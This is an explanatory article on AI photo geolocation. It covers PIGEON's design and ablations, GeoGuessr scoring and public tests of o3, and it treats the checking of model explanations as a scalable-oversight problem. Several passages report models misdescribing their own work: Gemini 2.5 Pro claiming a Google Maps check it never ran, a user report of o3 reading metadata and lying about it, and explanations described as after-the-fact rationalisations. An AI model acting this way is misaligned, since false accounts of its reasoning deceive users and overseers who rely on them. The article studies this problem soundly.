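# AI Photo Geolocation and the Problem of Checking It

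## What photo geolocation is, and what it would mean to check it

Photo geolocation means working out where a photograph was taken from what it shows. Many image files carry metadata, stored data (usually in a format called EXIF) that can include the camera's coordinates, and reading those takes no skill. Geolocation is needed when the metadata is missing or untrustworthy. People have long done it for fun, and *Condé Nast Traveler* has run a "Where are you?" contest since 1993. Open-source analysts, who establish facts from public material such as photos, maps and satellite images, do it as part of their work. In the last few years, vision-language models, AI models that take images and text as input and answer in text, have become very good at it. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) judged that the models' accuracy rivals that of the best human experts, but that many of them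 are "startlingly bad" at explaining which evidence in the image led to the answer.

Radu Casapu, the 2025 world champion of the geography game GeoGuessr, wrote out his reasoning about where one street scene was, and *Geolocation*, a Georgia Tech slide deck, reproduces it. A car in the picture has a black number plate with white characters, which fits Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. The back of a signpost shows that traffic keeps left. A bend is marked with black chevrons on a yellow background, a design used in Malaysia, Indonesia and some other countries. Another sign has text in English and Arabic, which Casapu took to indicate a Muslim-majority country that Britain once colonised, so Malaysia rather than Indonesia or Singapore. The electricity poles are round, concrete and bare at the top, which is more common in Malaysia than in Indonesia. Coconut palms suggest the coast, perhaps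 of Perak or Selangor. Casapu concluded that the scene was certainly in Malaysia and likely in a coastal region such as Perak.

Each of these details is a clue, a visible feature that makes some places more likely than others. Only the bilingual sign nearly identifies the country by itself. Each of the others fits several countries, and the answer is a place that fits them all. *Geolocation* points out that the steps of such an argument can come in any order, unlike those of a mathematical proof. A reader can therefore test any one clue alone.

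### GeoGuessr and its rules

Much of the evidence about human and machine skill comes from GeoGuessr, a game the Swedish developer Anton Wallén released in 2013. Players see a scene from Google Street View, Google's collection of 360-degree street-level panoramas, and guess its location by placing a pin on a world map. A classic game has five rounds worth up to 5,000 points each. The competitive form is the duel, in which two players see the same scenes. According to the *Beginner's Guide to Geoguessr*, by the player community Plonk It, each starts with 6,000 points of "health" and loses the difference in score whenever the opponent's guess is better. Once one player has guessed, the other has 15 seconds left. Ranked players are grouped into divisions from Bronze to Champion, with the top 0.01% in the Champion Division. Research papers call this group "Champion-tier".

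How hard a round is depends on what the player may do. In "Moving" games, the player can travel along the road, in principle as far as the next town sign. "No Move" games allow turning and zooming from one spot. In "NMPZ" games (no moving, panning or zooming), the player gets a single fixed image, which is also what a model usually gets. GeoGuessr keeps a separate rating for each mode. Readers need to know the mode to interpret a claim that a machine beat a human. For instance, the human opponents of PIGEON, a specialised system from 2023 that beat a leading professional, could move, while the system saw only four still images from the starting point.

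Street View also offers clues that an ordinary photograph lacks. In another scene in *Geolocation*, Casapu noticed the bed of the truck carrying Google's camera at the bottom edge of the image. He knew that Google had used a truck in several US territories, including the Virgin Islands and American Samoa. Players also know which countries Street View does not cover and rule them out. None of this helps with a tourist's snapshot, so a GeoGuessr rating is only a partial guide to how well a person or an AI would locate photographs in general.

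### How to score a guess

Research papers mostly report the share of guesses that land within a fixed distance of the true place. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier work in using five radii: 1 km (roughly the right street), 25 km (city), 200 km (region), 750 km (country) and 2,500 km (continent). These labels are approximate because the radii ignore borders. A guess in the wrong country counts as correct at the "country" radius if it is only 50 km away, while a guess at the wrong end of Russia fails, so some studies count correct country names separately.

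The other common measure is the GeoGuessr score, which falls exponentially with distance. The supplement to *PIGEON* gives an approximate formula for the world map, which the researchers inferred by recording results from the game:

score(x) = 5000 · e^(−x / 1492.7)

Here x is the error in kilometres. For errors of 10, 100 and 1,000 km it gives the following.

| Error | x / 1492.7 | Score | Smallest of the five radii that counts it as correct |
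|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 0.0067 | 4,967 | 25 km |
| 100 km | 0.0670 | 4,676 | 200 km |
| 1,000 km | 0.6699 | 2,559 | 2,500 km |

The score halves for roughly every additional 1,035 km. This figure applies only to the world map. On a map of a single country, the score drops much faster, so scores from different maps cannot be compared.

The score changes little at short range. Reducing an error from 10 km to 1 km gains about 30 points out of 5,000, although that improvement matters a great deal to anyone trying to find a particular house. Totals can also hide very different performances. Five guesses that are each 350 km off earn about 19,800 points, while four guesses 10 km off and a fifth 10,000 km off earn about 19,900. Somebody who has to rely on a single answer would want to know whether a high average comes from moderate errors every time or from accurate guesses with an occasional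 huge miss.

### Machine methods before 2023

The first system to attempt geolocation across the whole globe was *IM2GPS* (Hays and Efros, 2008). It reduced each photo to numbers describing its colours, textures, lines and layout, searched a collection of location-tagged photos from the website Flickr for the closest match, and returned that match's coordinates. Their later account, *Large-Scale Image Geolocalization* (2015), puts the collection at 6,472,304 photos. On 237 test photos, the closest match was within 200 km of the true location 16% of the time, about 16 times better than chance. With a collection of only 90 photos, the method did no better than chance. Only about half of the successes were matches to the very same place, such as a famous landmark. The rest came from a more general likeness, such as that between one desert and another.

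*PlaNet* (Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin, 2016) treated geolocation as a classification problem instead of a search. It divided the globe into 26,263 cells, smaller where people take more photos, and trained a neural network on 91 million photos to assign each cell a probability. The network could therefore divide the probability for a photo of a fjord between Norway and New Zealand. It placed 37.6% of the Im2GPS test photos within 200 km, against 32.1% for an improved Im2GPS, though PlaNet had trained on 14 times as much data. It also won 28 of 50 GeoGuessr rounds against ten well-travelled people, who were not allowed to pan or zoom. The paper calls this superhuman, which is generous, since PlaNet's median error was 1,132 km, against 2,321 km for the humans, and the humans were not chosen for their skill at the game. The next change came from models that were not built for geography. CLIP,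 which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with text from 400 million captioned images, and Haas and colleagues used it as the base of PIGEON. Today's vision-language models can be used without such adaptation: a user can ask them where a photo was taken. Talreja and colleagues find that they roughly match the purpose-built systems.

### Checking the answer and checking the reasons

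Im2GPS and PlaNet returned only a place. A vision-language model also returns an explanation for its choice, so its output can be checked in two ways. An answer check compares the proposed place with the true one. A computer can do this easily, and all the measures above are versions of it. A reasoning check examines each clue in the explanation to determine whether it is in the photo, whether it points to the place named, and whether the model used it.

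A model can name the right place and still give a false explanation. Talreja and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a village scene with a bus stop and asked for the location and the reasons for choosing it. The model correctly answered Ukraine, so a country-level check of the answer would count it as a success. But its explanation ended by stating that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact spot, when the model had no access to Google Maps or any other tool.

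The easiest thing to check is whether a clue is in the photo, because that only requires looking. A person who has never been to Malaysia can see whether a number plate is black. Small or blurred details are harder, and even a careful observer may be unable to tell whether the lettering described in the explanation is on the sign. An invented clue is one that an explanation cites but the photo does not contain.

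Judging whether a clue points to the place named takes knowledge that most people lack. In another scene from the same study, this one in Czechia, Gemini 2.5 Pro saw a white roadside post with an orange reflector and identified it as the standard German design. Joshua Diao, a Champion Division player and one of the paper's authors, recognised the post, with its black stripe and two orange marks, as a type found in Czechia and Slovakia. A layperson checking the explanation against the image would have seen the post and found nothing wrong. For this reason, *GeoRC* asked its experts to describe a feature and the area where it occurs, instead of just calling something "an Austria bollard".

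Checking whether the model used the clue is harder still, because neither the photo nor the text can settle it. A faithful explanation names what produced the answer. Suppose a model recognises a photo because it saw nearly the same image in its training data. It can still list poles and palm trees that are in the photo and do suggest Malaysia, even though none of them produced the answer. *Geolocation* takes the view that the explanations of current models are "rationalizations, not introspection", meaning that the model settles on a place and then finds support for it. The slides acknowledge that human experts may do the same, since a champion often recognises a country too fast to have worked it out from clues, but they argue that an expert's reasons are accurate and useful either way. That seems right for teaching, or for confirming one particular location. Such reasons are less useful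 for predicting when a system will fail, because that depends on what the system responds to, not on the explanation it can give.

Changing the picture and seeing how the answer changes can show which clues a model uses, without relying on its explanation. Weyand and colleagues did this with PlaNet, which offered no explanations. They slid a grey box across a photo and recorded how much probability the network still gave to the correct cell. In a Norwegian scene, the probability fell most when the box covered the snowy mountains, while the house in the foreground mattered little. In a photo of Shanghai, covering the palm trees raised the probability, because palms are uncommon there and had led the network to favour other places. The method can miss a clue when two are each enough to identify the country, because hiding one may change nothing even though the model relies on both.

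The answer check isn't always available, because it requires somebody to know the true place already. Somebody does in a game or a benchmark, but in an investigation the true place is usually what is in dispute. Frederick Cook claimed to have made the first ascent of Denali, in Alaska, in 1906, and offered a photograph of the summit as proof. In August 1956 *Life* magazine published a matching photograph, from Bradford Washburn's investigation of the claim, of a small rock pinnacle 19¼ miles from the mountain's south peak and only 5,400 feet up. The caption, which *Geolocation* reproduces, added that the soft snowdrifts and the rock strata were of a kind found only at low altitude. Settling the dispute took half a century and, in effect, a reasoning check on the contents of the picture. A GeoGuessr guess with the same error, 31 km, would get an excellent score of about 4,900 points.

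An analyst with a new photo and a model's answer is in a similar position. The model's record on past tests gives only the odds that the answer is right. If the model gets the country right nine times in ten, the analyst still cannot tell whether this answer is one of the errors, and the test photos may have looked quite different from this photo. If the answer is an exact spot, the analyst can compare the photo with satellite or street-level images of that spot, where such images exist. If the answer is only a region, there is little to compare, and the analyst must rely mostly on the stated clues.

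AI safety researchers call a general form of this problem scalable oversight: how people can supervise AI systems on tasks where the systems are better than they are. Ordinary supervision assumes that the supervisor can recognize a good answer, as a teacher does when marking homework. This assumption fails when the supervisor can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one. Alternative methods are hard to evaluate for the same reason, since nobody can say afterwards whether the supervisor judged well on a task that is truly beyond people. Photo geolocation appeals to designers of supervision experiments because the experimenter can know the correct coordinates. The experimenter can withhold them, have a less skilled judge accept or reject the model's answer based on its explanation, and then use the coordinates to count how many wrong answers the judge accepted.

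## PIGEON, the specialised system that beat a leading GeoGuessr player

PIGEON (short for Predicting Image Geolocations) began as a class project at Stanford University. Three graduate students who played GeoGuessr, Lukas Haas, Michal Skreta and Silas Alberti, wanted to build a program that could beat strong human players. On 13 May 2023 Haas announced, in a post that DailyAI reproduces, that PIGEON had beaten the professional Trevor Rainbolt. A preprint written with their course teacher, Chelsea Finn, followed in July, and the final version appeared in 2024 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. General vision-language models have since matched specialised systems of this kind, but PIGEON is still a good system to study because Haas and colleagues described each component and measured its contribution.

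### From four views to coordinates

PIGEON takes a Street View panorama as four square pictures, facing 90 degrees apart. The image half of CLIP turns each picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises its content, with similar pictures getting similar lists. PIGEON averages the four embeddings, and another network layer turns the average into a probability for each of 2,203 cells on the map. A separate search then picks an exact point. The training set contained 400,000 pictures, four from each of 100,000 locations sampled from GeoGuessr.

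PIGEON's cells follow administrative borders, whereas many earlier systems used rectangles, whose edges Haas and colleagues said don't correspond to anything on the ground. Road markings and signs change at national borders, and administrative boundaries often run along rivers and mountain ranges, where the landscape changes too. The algorithm started from the smallest administrative districts in a public database and merged neighbours until every cell held a minimum number of training photos, never merging across a national border. Where an urban district held far too many photos, the algorithm looked for dense groups of photo locations, which tend to form around popular places, and split the district so that each new cell took in the ground closest to one group.

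Before teaching the network to choose cells, the researchers continued CLIP's original training, in which the network learns to match pictures with their captions. Street View scenes have no captions, so the team generated them from templates and public data. A caption could give the region and country, the climate zone, the compass direction of the view, the month, and which side of the road people drive on. A typical component is "This location has a temperate oceanic climate." The researchers included the month because the network might otherwise have learned to treat snow as a sign of a polar latitude, when the picture may just have been taken in January.

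The next step, training the network to choose cells, needed a loss function, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. The usual choice for a classification problem depends only on the probability given to the correct cell. If the network puts its remaining probability on the wrong continent, it pays no more than if it had put it on the cell next door. Haas and colleagues replaced the single correct answer with a target for every cell:

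y_i = exp(−[d(g_i, x) − d(g_true, x)] / 75)

Here x is the true location, g_i is the centre of cell i, g_true is the centre of the cell that contains x, and d is the distance over the Earth's surface in kilometres. The correct cell always has a target of 1, and the targets of other cells shrink as their centres get further away. A larger constant than 75 would spread the credit more widely. The loss for one training scene adds up over all the cells, with p_i the probability that the network gives to cell i:

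L = −Σ y_i · ln(p_i)

Take a made-up map of four cells, and two networks that give the correct cell the same probability but distribute the rest differently.

| Cell | Distance from photo to cell centre | Target | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cell | 30 km | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Next door | 60 km | 0.670 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Same region | 180 km | 0.135 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Far away | 1,030 km | 0.000002 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

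The usual loss is −ln(0.60), or 0.51, for both networks. PIGEON's loss is 1.66 for network A and 3.47 for network B, so training pushes a network like B to shift probability from distant wrong locations to ones nearer the true location.

This affects how to read the probabilities, because the loss is smallest when they are proportional to the targets. In this example, that means 55% for the correct cell, 37% for the one next door and 7% for the third. Even a network that could identify the place perfectly would learn to spread its probabilities this way. The formula can also give a neighbouring cell a target above 1 if the photo lies at the edge of a large cell and is closer to the neighbour's centre than to the centre of its own cell.

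To turn its cell predictions into coordinates, PIGEON compares the new scene with scenes from its training set. The researchers grouped the training locations in each cell into clusters and averaged the embeddings in each cluster. PIGEON takes the five most probable cells, finds the best-matching cluster in each, and chooses among these clusters based on both the closeness of the match and the probability of the cell. Within the chosen cluster, it finds the training scene whose embedding is closest to that of the new scene and returns the training scene's coordinates. This is the search method of Im2GPS, restricted to a shortlist produced by a classifier. PIGEON therefore has only 100,000 possible answers, and it can come within 1 km of the true location only if the training set includes a location that close.

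### Results, and what each component added

The researchers tested PIGEON on 5,000 Street View locations kept out of the training data. It picked the correct country 92.0% of the time and placed 40.4% of its guesses within 25 km of the true location and 5.4% within 1 km. The median error was 44.4 km and the mean error 251.6 km, because a minority of very large misses raised the mean. The average GeoGuessr score was 4,525. In *Artificial intelligence can find your location in photos, worrying privacy experts*, Brumfiel (2023) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that PIGEON picked the correct country 95% of the time, a figure closer to the share of guesses within 750 km (94.5%).

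PIGEON was much more accurate in built-up places. Its median error was under 10 km for the most densely populated fifth of the 5,000 locations. Haas and colleagues had expected this, since a town street has more signs, buildings and vehicles than a country road.

To find out what each component added, PIGEON's developers ran ablations, removing the components one after another and measuring how much worse the system got. The table below gives the results in reverse order, starting with a plain CLIP encoder that sees a single picture.

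| Version | Correct country | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with a cell layer, one picture | 72.1% | 1.3% | 24.1% | 148.0 km |
| + distance-smoothed loss | 74.7% | 0.9% | 24.2% | 131.1 km |
| + four pictures | 87.6% | 1.1% | 32.5% | 60.8 km |
| + retraining CLIP's last layer | 87.9% | 1.1% | 32.7% | 61.8 km |
| + predicting climate, season and similar facts as side tasks | 88.0% | 1.2% | 33.2% | 60.6 km |
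| + cells that follow borders | 89.4% | 1.2% | 34.5% | 55.5 km |
| + training on generated captions | 91.1% | 1.3% | 35.0% | 50.0 km |
| + comparison with known locations | 91.8% | 4.8% | 39.9% | 45.5 km |
| + leaving CLIP's last layer fixed after caption training (full PIGEON) | 92.0% | 5.4% | 40.4% | 44.4 km |

By far the largest gain came from showing the network all four sides of the scene, which raised country accuracy by 12.9 percentage points and more than halved the median error. A holiday snapshot shows only one side, so the headline figures overstate how well the same design would do with an ordinary photo. As its formula suggests, the new loss brought wrong guesses closer to the true location, cutting the mean error from 990 to 877 km, though the share of guesses within 1 km fell slightly. The comparison with known locations nearly quadrupled that share but hardly changed how often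 PIGEON found the right country.

These figures depend on the order in which the researchers removed the system's components. In the sequence above, caption training reduces the median error by 5.5 km. But when Haas and colleagues removed only caption training from the complete system, the median error rose by 13.4 km, from 44.4 to 57.8 km. With captions that named only the place, the error was 49.4 km, so the text about climate, season, direction and driving side accounted for the other 5 km. Captions may help more in the full system because the final search also relies on the embeddings that caption training improves.

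### The games against people

The team built a browser extension that let PIGEON play GeoGuessr. It waited for the scene to load, hid the game's buttons and menus, took a screenshot in each of the four compass directions, sent the pictures to a server and placed the guess that came back. It could also wait for a random interval to look more like a person.

In a blind experiment, PIGEON played 458 duels against opponents from every level of the game. Duels vary in length, and the researchers don't report the total number of rounds. PIGEON's typical error was smaller than that of players in every division, including the Champion Division. Its errors were larger than on the 5,000 test locations, which the researchers attribute to the game showing harder scenes as a duel goes on. The Decoder's *This AI knows where you took which photo* describes a round shown in a screenshot in the paper, in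 which PIGEON was 11 km off and its opponent 788 km off. Under the game's approximate scoring formula, that is about 4,960 points against 2,950.

PIGEON's opponents had the advantage of being able to move around, but a bot can limit that advantage by guessing early and starting the 15-second countdown. The researchers also checked whether PIGEON had seen the places before, and found that about 1.8% of the game locations were within 100 metres of a training location. They argue that this is harmless because a top player will have seen more locations over a career than PIGEON did in training. The overlap is in any case too small to explain a clear lead.

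In a separate match, PIGEON played Trevor Rainbolt, a professional player with a large online following. PIGEON won all six games, each played over several rounds on the world map, and the games drew millions of viewers. Rainbolt had played against machines before. "We're just the first AI that won against Rainbolt," Alberti told Brumfiel. If the two sides had been equally good, PIGEON would have had a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six games, so the result is decent evidence that it was better than Rainbolt at that format. The result is much weaker evidence of how PIGEON compares with other professionals, and the 458 duels are better evidence for that comparison.

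Haas and colleagues described PIGEON as the "first computer vision model to reliably beat the most experienced players" of GeoGuessr. Talreja and colleagues dispute this. In 2026 they compared champion players with general models, but not with PIGEON itself, and concluded that humans are still slightly ahead.

### PIGEOTTO, the version for ordinary photos

PIGEON was built for Street View panoramas. For other images, the team trained a second model, PIGEOTTO, which takes a single picture. Its design is nearly the same, but it uses 2,076 cells, a constant of 65 instead of 75 in the loss, and 40 candidate cells instead of five in the final search. The team trained PIGEOTTO on 4,166,186 location-tagged photos from Flickr and 340,579 photos of landmarks from Wikipedia, with no Street View images.

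Haas and colleagues compared PIGEOTTO with earlier systems on five standard photo collections. The strongest earlier system was usually GeoDecoder, which Brandon Clark and colleagues published in 2023.

| Test set | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 750 km | GeoDecoder within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Im2GPS (237 photos) | 70.5 km | 40.9% | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| Im2GPS3k | 147.3 km | 36.7% | 72.4% | 61.0% |
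| YFCC4k (Flickr) | 383.0 km | 23.7% | 62.2% | 50.0% |
| YFCC26k (Flickr) | 333.3 km | 25.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| GWS15k (Street View) | 415.4 km | 9.2% | 65.7% | 26.9% |

PIGEOTTO was better than its predecessors at finding the right part of the world, but not always at finding the exact spot. On the original Im2GPS photos, it placed 40.9% within 25 km, compared with 50.2% for GeoDecoder.

The results in the first four rows look less impressive because 58% to 77% of the test photos in those collections came from within 100 metres of a photo in the Flickr training data. A system can do well on such a test by recognising much-photographed places. Only 8% of GWS15k locations had a training photo that close, and PIGEOTTO made its largest improvement over GeoDecoder on that test. Haas and colleagues concluded that PIGEOTTO was the first system to generalise to places it had not seen. That seems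 fair, but GWS15k had not been released, so they rebuilt it using the published method and did not test on exactly the same images as Clark's team.

PIGEOTTO's accuracy varied widely across the published examples. It placed a photo of the Capilano Suspension Bridge near Vancouver within about a kilometre, a picture of somebody drinking from a red cup within 13 km, and a close-up of leaves within 671 km. It failed on photos of a water bottle and a buoy at sea. It also confused two wine regions, Victoria in Australia and Marlborough in New Zealand.

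Brumfiel tested the Stanford system on five of his own photos, none of which had been online, so they could not have been in its training data. It placed a campsite in Yellowstone to within about 35 miles and a street in San Francisco to within a few blocks. It placed a photo from Wyoming more than a hundred miles away in Colorado, and it mistook the Snake River Canyon in Idaho for the Kawarau Gorge in New Zealand. Brumfiel thought the two landscapes looked remarkably alike, so the mistake is understandable, but a user who did not already know the answer would have had no sign that this guess was wrong by thousands of miles and the San Francisco one was nearly exact.

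### What an overseer can inspect

PIGEON and PIGEOTTO return coordinates without any explanation. They therefore cannot cite an invented clue, but an overseer also has no claim to compare with the photo. Any check of their reasoning has to examine their internals.

The probabilities over the cells are the easiest part of PIGEON's output to interpret. Haas and colleagues calculated how widely PIGEON's probability was spread for each test scene, and the most uncertain cases included tunnels, open water, dark places, forests, interiors and football stadiums. An overseer could sensibly treat a wide spread as a warning, but a narrow one is weaker reassurance because the network can assign a high probability to the wrong cell. The exact percentages also need careful interpretation, because the loss trains the network to share probability among neighbouring cells even when the photo leaves no doubt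 about the place.

The final search is more concrete because each answer is the location of one particular training scene, which a person with access to the training set could compare with the new one. If both show the same road junction, the answer is very probably right, but a match between two views of dry hills under a blue sky is weak evidence. In either case, the comparison shows that the network treats the two scenes as similar, but not which features the similarity is based on.

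An attention map is a heat map laid over a picture, meant to show which regions contributed most to a result. Haas and colleagues published two, for a scene in Canada and one in New Zealand, and observed that the bright areas fell on things professional players look at, such as vegetation, road markings, utility poles and signs. They argued that this makes the model's strong performance explainable, and that such maps might reveal strategies players have not discovered.

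Two pictures are not much evidence for a claim that broad. The researchers also made the maps by giving the network the correct caption (for instance, "This photo is located in Canada") and marking the regions that matched it. The maps therefore show what in the picture agrees with the true answer, which may differ from what led PIGEON to its own answer. This difference matters most when PIGEON is wrong, which is when an overseer most needs to understand its answer. A bright patch on a utility pole also doesn't show whether the network responded to the pole's shape, its material or the way the camera rendered it. And a heat map can't mark the location of a property of the whole image, such as its sharpness or colour balance. Covering the pole and watching the probabilities, as the PlaNet researchers did with a grey box, would be a more direct test of whether the pole mattered.

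Ablations are firmer evidence than the maps because they involve a real intervention. But they intervene on the system's design and report an average over 5,000 scenes. They show that captions about climate and driving side improve PIGEON overall. An overseer can't use them to determine whether the side of the road influenced a particular guess of Kenya.

In another experiment, the researchers trained extra network layers to predict other facts from PIGEON's embeddings. These layers predicted the right climate zone, out of 28, for 75% of scenes and the right month for 45%. The embeddings clearly contain information about climate and season, but a network can contain information that doesn't affect a particular answer. This experiment therefore also doesn't show that PIGEON used climate to locate any scene.

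### Clues that exist only in Street View

Clues that come from the way Google took the pictures, which players call "meta", deserve suspicion in any system trained on Street View. The champions who wrote explanations for Talreja and colleagues cited these clues often enough that the study gave them their own category, covering the mapping car, camera quality and the extent of Google's coverage.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) collected a detailed account of these clues from SamPatt, a competitive player. Players sort Street View images into generations: the second has low resolution, the third is good but shows a distinctive blur around the car, and the fourth is the sharpest. Most countries have only one or two generations, and players can recognise some countries immediately from the look of the pictures, with India the best example. In Nigeria and Tunisia, an escort car follows the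 mapping car. In Senegal, Montenegro and Albania, the software that joined the pictures left large rifts in the sky. One road in Turkey was photographed in thick fog. Geometas' *Kenya Metas*, a guide for players, lists the snorkel (a raised air intake) on the front of Google's vehicle among the signs of Kenya. According to the guide, pictures taken since 2022 show a different vehicle, which may have a snorkel, an antenna, both or neither.

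These clues are excellent in the game, where a large rift in the sky narrows the choice to a few countries at a glance, but worthless outside it. They can also become outdated. A 2022 update brought fourth-generation pictures to Nigeria, Senegal and Rwanda, so anyone who had memorised the older look had to learn a new one. A trained network would need new training data.

Training rewards whatever predicts the location in the training pictures, so it would have pushed PIGEON towards using such clues. Haas and colleagues were aware of the general danger, as their precaution about snow shows, but none of their ablations hid the car or evened out the picture quality.

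There is independent evidence that CLIP, the network PIGEON builds on, is sensitive to cameras. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether the embeddings of 47 image encoders record how a picture was taken as well as what it shows. They hid 95% of each photo, leaving too little to recognise the subject, and trained a simple classifier to predict the camera's manufacturer from the embedding. With every encoder of CLIP's type, the classifier was right more than 20% of the time, and with some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. They also compared whole photos by finding each one's ten nearest neighbours, the photos with the most similar embeddings. For the version of CLIP that PIGEON builds on, 70% of these neighbours came from the same broad type of camera, smartphone or not, compared with 53% to 59% for the other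 five encoders tested this way. PIGEON's final step is also a nearest-neighbour search, although its extra training on captions may have weakened or strengthened this sensitivity.

A rough comparison suggests how much Street View training helped. An early version of PIGEON, which used a single picture and neither the captions nor the final search, had a median error of 131 km on Street View scenes and placed 83% of them within 750 km. PIGEOTTO, which had the full design and about 45 times as many training photos but none from Street View, had a median error of 415 km on the Street View scenes of GWS15k and placed 66% within 750 km. The two test sets differ, and much of the gap may come from training on ordinary roadsides, which Flickr users seldom photograph, rather than from cues left by the camera. Painting out the car and degrading all the pictures to the same quality would show how much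 came from the camera. Haas and colleagues have kept the model's weights private for privacy and safety reasons, so an outside group would need their cooperation to run that test.

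## The spring 2025 tests of o3, and ruling out hidden data and remembered images

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. ChatGPT users could upload a picture and watch o3 crop it, enlarge details and search the web before replying. About two weeks later, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3 a family holiday photo of a beach under a cloudy sky. o3 correctly identified the beach as Marina State Beach, near Monterey, California.

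The reasons o3 gave were tan sand, medium surf, a sparse dune, a kite with an American-looking design and the grey skies common in a Californian winter. These fit a long stretch of coast, and none of them singles out Marina. According to PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo, Is There Any Hope for Vacation Privacy?* (2025), surfers later told Piper that the waves, sky, sand and slope of the beach hold more information than she had realised. That makes a correct guess less surprising, but it doesn't show that o3 used the information. Some readers suspected that the model had help from something other than the picture.

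### The rival explanations

The simplest suspicion was that o3 read the location from metadata, since it could run small programs to extract the coordinates stored in an image file. *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) relays a user's report that o3 had once done this and then lied about it. The step was visible in the reasoning trace, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. File names can also reveal the location. One team building a geolocation benchmark got unbelievably good results, even from weak models, until it noticed that its own software was putting the location in the file names.

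o3 might also have used the user's internet address, from which a website can estimate where somebody is. Willison photographed a street near his home in El Granada, California. o3 first guessed Cambria, about 200 miles away, and offered the El Granada area as its second choice. Willison reasonably took the wrong first guess as a sign that o3 hadn't read the photo's coordinates. But he then discovered that o3 had his approximate location, which may have influenced its second choice. Google's Gemini app cited his current location in its answer. When he sent the photo to Gemini 2.5 Pro through Google's interface for programmers instead, the model confidently named a restaurant patio in Cayucos, far down the coast.

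ChatGPT could also draw on a user's earlier conversations, and Willison had to switch this memory off to get a fair test. Sam Patterson, the competitive GeoGuessr player whose notes on Street View cameras Willison had collected, gave o3 a photo from a trail near his home, and it identified the exact trailhead. When he asked how, o3's answer mentioned that he lived nearby.

A model can also use web search, for example to look up the address of a business named in a photo. That would be useful to an investigator, but it shows little about what the model can infer from the landscape, and it makes comparisons with a person who isn't allowed to search unfair.

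Readers also suspected contamination, meaning that the test images, or near copies of them, were in the model's training data. A model trained on a photo labeled with its location may reproduce that location without working it out from the image.

Luck is another possible explanation. Piper's beach photo became famous because o3 located it correctly, and few people would have shared a photo that o3 placed in the wrong state. If thousands of users try their own pictures, some will get remarkably accurate answers even from a mediocre system.

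### Scott Alexander's five pictures

A week later Scott Alexander tried to rule out most of these explanations in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. One of his five pictures came from Street View, and the other four were old personal photos that had never been online. He took a screenshot of each, pasted it into Microsoft Paint and saved it as a new file, which removed the original metadata. He also mirrored every picture. Only one showed a place within a thousand miles of where he was. He then gave the pictures to o3 with a long prompt that Piper had written.

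| Picture | True location | o3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, featureless plain (Street View) | Near Amistad, on the Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, the Llano Estacado, but a point about 110 miles away |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | Kala Pattar, a few miles north of Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km |
| College dormitory room | Sonoma State University, California | A large public university in the US, with Ohio State as an example |
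| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest, then England, then Wisconsin |
| Close-up of brown river water | The Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | The Ganges near Varanasi, with the Mekong fourth |

Alexander then opened a new chat and told o3 that the river picture dated from 2008. This time o3 ranked the Mekong first, but it chose a stretch near Phnom Penh, over a thousand miles from Chiang Saen. He also tried a photo of the whole house in Westland. o3 placed it in Richfield, Minnesota, and gave about a 70% chance to the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area and about 10% to Michigan and Ontario together.

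The misses are evidence that o3 was not using hidden coordinates. Such coordinates would have worked as well for a dormitory room or a lawn as for a mountain, but o3 did best on two open landscapes, as one would expect if it was working from the pictures.

Re-saving the screenshots completely rules out metadata as a source of clues. The internet address couldn't have helped either, since a connection from the United States gives no hint of Nepal. Alexander also relied on his distance from Nepal to rule out memory of earlier chats, but that argument is weaker, because a user can mention an old trip from anywhere. He wrote that he had never given o3 any reason to think he had been to Nepal. If he had used a fresh account with memory switched off, readers wouldn't have had to trust his recollection. He had the same problem with the river, where he couldn't prove that the new chat shared nothing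 with the old one.

If a photo is unpublished, o3 can't have been trained on that exact image or found it on the web, though it may have been trained on many other people's photos of the same trail. Mirroring was meant to make matching with Street View harder, but a ridge or a field looks much the same in reverse, and a network may still recognise it. Mirroring also damages legitimate clues by reversing lettering, shadows and the side of the road on which people drive. None of these measures prevents a web search. Piper's prompt told o3 to ask for permission before searching and to work without metadata or the user's address, but a prompt can't enforce these instructions, so the tester still has to check whether o3 followed them.

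The Nepal answer was the most striking, and readers argued about it. In *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, Alexander quoted one who thought the flag had revealed the location. This reader argued that somebody planting a fantasy flag among high, bare rocks is quite likely to be near Mount Everest, so o3 could have guessed the area without any knowledge of the rocks. Alexander replied that o3's reasoning concerned the trail to Everest Base Camp, which passes through Gorak Shep, and not just the camp. But the coordinates o3 gave were closer to the camp than to where he had stood. He then tried other mountains, and o3 correctly identified the upper slopes of Mount Fuji. It placed a close-up from Mount Olympus in the American Midwest, and with the full photo it named Olympus only on its third guess.

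A guess based on where people like to take pictures will fail in places few people visit. The flag argument isn't an accusation of cheating, though, because people are part of what a photo shows.

### What readers found

A reader who called himself Disordered Fermion ran the most thorough of the readers' tests. He used Piper's prompt on ten photos, each in a separate chat and with its metadata removed. o3 came within about 3 km on four of them, which showed a valley in Jerusalem, a resort in Costa Rica, a state park in Maryland and an old car factory in Detroit. It missed three others by 230, 280 and 760 km, and the remaining three by 3,800, 5,500 and 10,500 km. The largest error was for a scene from central Illinois that o3 placed in Japan. The median error was about 255 km.

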